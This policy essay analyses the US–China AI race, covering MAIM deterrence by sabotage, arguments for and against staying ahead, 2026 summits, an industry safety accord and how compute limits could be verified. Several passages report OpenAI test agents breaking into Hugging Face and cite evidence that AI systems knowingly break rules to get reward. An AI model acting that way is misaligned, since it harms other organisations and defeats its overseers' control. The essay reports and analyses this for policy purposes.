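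Hendrycks and colleagues compare the risk that governments might accept in an AI race with the risk that scientists accepted in 1945. Before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable. Compton's limit was three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk lower. Officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of an AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. That is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is imperfect because Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from physics, and nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI as reliably.

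Even a perfect solution to the alignment problem would leave some dangers, because an obedient AI would also obey a dictator. Katzke and Futerman add that if an AI can defeat foreign armies, the few people who control it could stage a coup at home. A race makes this harder to prevent because the project has to be quick and secret, while laws and institutions usually take time and public debate to develop. Faster computers can do little to speed up that process.

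### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals can prevent a race to superintelligence by threatening each other's projects. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt and Wang had previously encouraged Washington to compete harder.

They argue that other countries have a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails, because a country that controls a superintelligence can dominate the others, and one that loses control of it puts everyone in danger. Those countries could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply with malware, and finally bomb the data centre. A country that expects this will not start the project.

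The threat works only if large AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they will, because nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries agree on what each kind of attack would mean and build data centres far from cities. It also proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, so that no country bombs a data centre that is only running ordinary chatbots. MAIM could begin without a treaty if countries shared the understanding that an attempt at domination would provoke sabotage. It could delay superintelligence while researchers work on safety.

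This advantage is also a weakness, because deterrence fails if one government does not share that understanding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about a leader who doubts the threat, or who wrongly thinks that a data centre is training a forbidden system. They also point out that cyber defences may improve, possibly with AI's help. If spying and hacking stop working, only missiles are left, and the first step in a dispute could be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want developers to protect their models better against terrorists, and some of that protection would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

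The threat may also become less effective over time. As algorithms and chips improve, a country could train a dangerous system with less equipment, spread over many places, leaving no single building to attack. MAIM might even encourage the kind of AI it is supposed to prevent, since a country that expects constant sabotage has a reason to build systems that are good at fighting human opponents.

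Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race also brings a risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. They think deterrence would be most worth considering if there were good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's domination was close. That is reasonable, but governments would have to judge the evidence when a mistake would do the most harm.

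Part of the idea has reached mainstream policy advice. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others would rather reduce the need for such threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the two countries show restraint, reassure each other and make themselves harder to hurt. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would serve the same purpose, because a country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to fear one. In the two-country illustration, this means a lower *e*.

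### The case for staying ahead

People who favour racing often accept that AI is dangerous, and some of them see the danger as a reason to go faster.

#### A lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of its lead to work on safety. A country six months ahead could stop for five months to study a worrying system and still be first, which a country two weeks ahead could not do. He hoped Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

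The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him on this point. When capabilities are public, a leader can be safer the further ahead it is. In the two-country illustration, too, a country certain to win would choose care, because its payoff would be 0.9 instead of 0.7. If the United States already has a large lead, giving it away could make everyone less safe.

But racing does not necessarily produce a large lead. If China speeds up in response, the gap may stay the same. A large lead also does not force a government to be careful. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to refrain from attacking and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more damage than Americans could bear.

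A laboratory accident in 2026 gives some idea of whether a leader in the race will use its lead to slow down for safety. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems already knowingly violate rules to get a reward. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

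OpenAI paused despite competition. If the United States was four months ahead of China, that lead was long enough for about eight such pauses. But OpenAI's closest competitors are American, so it could not count on the whole lead. It also paused only after the accident in which its agents attacked another organisation, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have paused for longer without competitors. The case is therefore evidence that a racing company can pause, but not that it will do so early enough or for long enough.

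#### Leaving the frontier to others

Another reason to race is that a careful developer who drops out does not stop anyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If the careful developers leave, the least careful ones may decide what happens. A careful developer at the frontier can also show others which precautions work.

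The strength of this reply depends on why the rival is careless. In the two-country illustration, a careful country racing a careless one faces a 24 per cent chance of disaster. If the careful country withdraws and its rival stays careless, the chance rises to 30 per cent. But if the rival was careless only because it had competition, it can now be careful, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. Someone who uses this reply to justify racing China therefore needs evidence that China would be careless even if nobody were racing it.

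Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a government is never certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because each can influence what the other does. They do not say whether a country should race if it did have that certainty.

#### Learning from more capable systems

Safety research may also need better AI. It is hard to learn how to control a very capable system by studying a weak one, and future systems could do much of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher. If so, slowing AI development would delay progress on safety as well as the arrival of dangerous systems.

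This is a good argument against stopping entirely, but a weaker one for going as fast as possible. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They also have to compete for computing power with colleagues who are trying to win. A slower developer would still get the better systems and have more time to learn from each one.

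#### Finding out who is stronger

In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter in a volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the world more stable. Her argument runs against the usual worry about speed, but it has a sound basis. Wars can start because two countries disagree about which is stronger and both expect to win. While no one knows how much advantage AGI would give, each government has to guess what its rival might soon be able to do, and may plan for the worst. If the advantage turns out to be modest, faster development would let governments find that out and stop preparing for domination sooner.

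Faster development may, however, leave governments knowing less about the balance of power than before, if new systems arrive more quickly than anyone can test them. Clear information can also make a close race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities can be perfectly safe, while the same teams with full knowledge face a 42 per cent chance of disaster. The model covers accidents, not war, so clearer information could make war less likely while making developers more careless.

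Even the effect on the risk of war depends on what governments learn. They can relax if they learn that no country is close to dominating another. But if China learned that the United States was a few weeks from dominance, it would have a reason to attack at once.

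## Can the United States and China compete and still agree on limits?

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. The American government says they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They did not agree to limit how capable either country's AI may become or how quickly it may improve.

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the next planned talks as the first on AI under Trump.

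### Three summits, two accounts

| Summit | What the Americans announced | What the Chinese announced |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | A government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in major military decisions | Coordination on security risks, with AI under human control |

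Bessent mentioned the protocol in a television interview during the Beijing summit, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Signal. At the time, banks were hurrying to fix serious flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed in widely used software. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef but does not mention AI. Two days after the fact sheet's release, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

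The two governments' September texts were closer to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, with another exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

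The White House also claimed that China had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". But China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. In the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, published in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi talks about artificial intelligence and only Trump talks about super intelligence.

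An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Washington would have needed to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the break-in. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel also depends on companies reporting their accidents promptly.

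Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. These points were still unclear two months later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism, less than the White House had announced.

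The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. If so, the two sides had to fit AI into an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test of these summits was whether their agreements became working arrangements.

### Human control of military decisions

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the interview, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

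These are different rules. Suppose a commander approves an attack on an air base, and AI-guided drones then choose hundreds of targets by themselves. The attack satisfies the second version because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises this question and finds no American answer to it.

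China's account of the talks contains only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control and doesn't mention armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Xi may well have agreed to it during the talks, since it extends what he agreed with Biden about nuclear weapons. But without a text, either government can later claim that it agreed to something narrower.

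Even a clear rule might have little effect in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person with ten seconds to approve a strike is involved but hardly makes the decision. A foreign government would also find it very hard to check whether such approvals were real, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

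There is little evidence of a wider agreement in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish these guardrails but doesn't say what they are, and China's account doesn't use the phrase. The article also treats an extension of the trade truce as agreed, whereas Reuters reported that the truce's fate would probably depend on a later meeting. The presidents therefore seem to have discussed minimum guardrails without adopting a set of rules.

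That later meeting is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump said Xi planned to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced anything further on AI.

### What each president refuses

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence). In the same speech, covered in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Xi called for more communication and coordination. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts these approaches, as The Business Times' *‘Under human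 control’* (2026) had in September.

The two positions are closer in practice than their tone suggests. Trump's objection leaves room for an incident channel, since it would not regulate anyone. Xi did not offer to slow Chinese AI development, and his government's Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in the field. It is also easier for the country that is behind to ask for coordination, because any limit on the most advanced models would bind American companies first. A better test of Xi's position would be whether he let foreigners inspect a Chinese data centre.

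### Slowing down without falling behind

Some of the people building frontier models want governments to go further. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In a statement published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

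Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement is a call to prepare, not to slow down now, and thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that someone who thinks current progress is safe could therefore sign it too.

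The letter was a response to competition as well as to the technology. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that each fear losing ground if they slow down alone. Altman, who usually favors moving fast, said after the July break-in that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

Amodei gave the idea a more definite form in September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, he proposed three steps:

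1. Developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company can take that step alone without losing much time. The second step requires competitors to agree with one another, and the third requires China to take part.

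Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more than that, he warns, Chinese projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this condition.

To estimate how much this allows, suppose the American lead is six months and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed.

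| American speed | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months |
| Half | Half | As long as both keep to it |

Under Amodei's condition, the United States can therefore slow down briefly on its own, and for much longer if China slows down too. His support for chip controls is consistent with this, because a larger lead allows a longer slowdown. The lead would also last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, because slower American progress would give them less to learn from.

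#### What would a Chinese lead do?

Amodei believes that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". He thinks Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States should not stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger without demonstrating it. One country could lead in model scores while another leads in cyber defence, robotics or the use of AI in factories. Bauschard argues that anyone who calls a lead dangerous has to name a specific capability that the other side cannot counter, such as cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems can neither detect nor recover from.

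He also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that these systems will obey their governments. Amodei could reply that either outcome would be bad: a Chinese system might escape, or it might obey. That would resolve the contradiction, but it wouldn't explain why an American lead would be much safer. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test two months before Amodei praised American companies for carefully preventing such risks.

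For his other objection, Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. If American companies built the large lead that Amodei wants as a safety margin, China could conclude that it was running out of time to act.

These criticisms show that Amodei has not established how bad a Chinese lead would be, but it could still be harmful. A cautious government might accept his condition for that reason alone. But it would have to guess how large a slowdown the condition permits, because there is no agreed way to measure the lead he wants to use up.

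### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. The accord, which Mascellino (2026) calls voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says it leaves open the possibility of federal legislation later. Because the accord is only "morally binding", a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but not a fine.

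The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by 31 December each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance.

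TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need to develop standards for these audits. The companies might therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what an auditor should check. They will also choose and pay the auditors.

None of these commitments limits how large a model a company may train or how quickly it may release the next one. If the controls work, they would make accidents like OpenAI's less likely. But no Chinese developer signed, and the accord gives Beijing no way to check what American companies are doing.

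### What a verifiable limit would need

The letter's signatories say the tools for a slowdown do not yet exist, SiliconANGLE reported. A limit that rivals could check would probably combine chip counts, data centre inspections and model tests, because each would miss things the others might catch.

#### Counting chips

Suppose the two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. A forbidden run would then need

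10²⁶ / (0.4 × 990 × 10¹² × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about a month on 100,000 chips, ten months on 10,000, or eight years on 1,000. Inspectors could therefore ignore small clusters, but their overall count would have to be very good. If a country had a million such chips and the inspectors found 97 per cent of them, the missing 30,000 could complete the run in just over three months.

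The United States and China have no shared count of advanced chips. Nvidia and TSMC know how many chips they make, and the Commerce Department has licensing records, but this information doesn't show where smuggled chips end up. Huawei's chips come from factories in China, where foreigners could count them only with Beijing's permission. Congress has not yet passed the bill that would require advanced American chips to report their location.

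#### Inspecting data centres

Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check, in which chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they were training and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to verify the log, ideally without learning the model's secrets.

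No agreement between the United States and China provides for such inspections. Inspections would also miss some of what worries the letter's signatories. Using thousands of AI agents to do AI research means running an existing model, not training a new one, so from outside it looks much like a busy chatbot service. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, and neither government is likely to willingly share that with its rival.

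#### Testing models

Model testing is the most developed of the three. CAISI and AISI already test advanced models, including Chinese ones. The US–China dialogue is supposed to cover testing methods, which the two countries could share without revealing a model's weights. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would see more than outsiders do.

But a test covers only the model a developer hands over, so it cannot reveal a stronger one kept secret. A treaty would need to name the test results that require a developer to stop, and someone the other country trusts would have to run the tests.

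Any limit on computing would also need regular revision. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, after two years a developer could reach the forbidden level of ability with an eighth of the operations the original limit allowed.

Rivals have solved similar problems by limiting only what they could check. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect those tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

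### Does leading help Washington negotiate?

Bessent said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China, and that he doubted China would discuss AI at all if it were ahead. This makes some sense, because the United States has chips that Chinese companies want, and a government is more likely to seek limits on a technology when its rival has the best version.

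According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed before the September summit that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. So each side attributes the talks to the other's weakness. A simpler explanation is that both feared what recent models could do to their banks and networks. This also fits the topics they have discussed most, which are criminals, accidents and misunderstandings.

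The nuclear precedent is mixed. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban, which supports Bessent. But in 1946, when the United States alone had the bomb, it failed to get an agreement on international control of atomic energy. The first treaty limiting both countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A lead gives a country something to bargain with but also less reason to accept limits on itself.

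The race framing has not stopped talks so far, though critics argue that it destroys the trust they need. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures, yet Xi still met Trump, and the official Chinese account did not mention chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that Beijing valued its relationship with Trump partly as a way to prevent further controls.

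The framing probably does more damage to agreements that require one side to give something up. A country loses almost nothing if it sets up an incident channel and the other side ignores it. If it slows down, it could lose its lead or its chance of catching up, and in a trust dilemma it accepts that risk only if it expects its rival to hold back too. Beijing has little reason to expect this from a government that says nothing will matter if China wins. Washington likewise has little reason to rely on a Chinese promise that it cannot check.

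Inspections would reduce the need for trust, but they take years to design and test. If Bessent is right, the United States should ask for them while it still leads. If he is wrong, waiting for a bigger lead gains nothing and may make China more suspicious. Bessent's aim for the dialogue is more modest. Before the Shenzhen summit, he told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.
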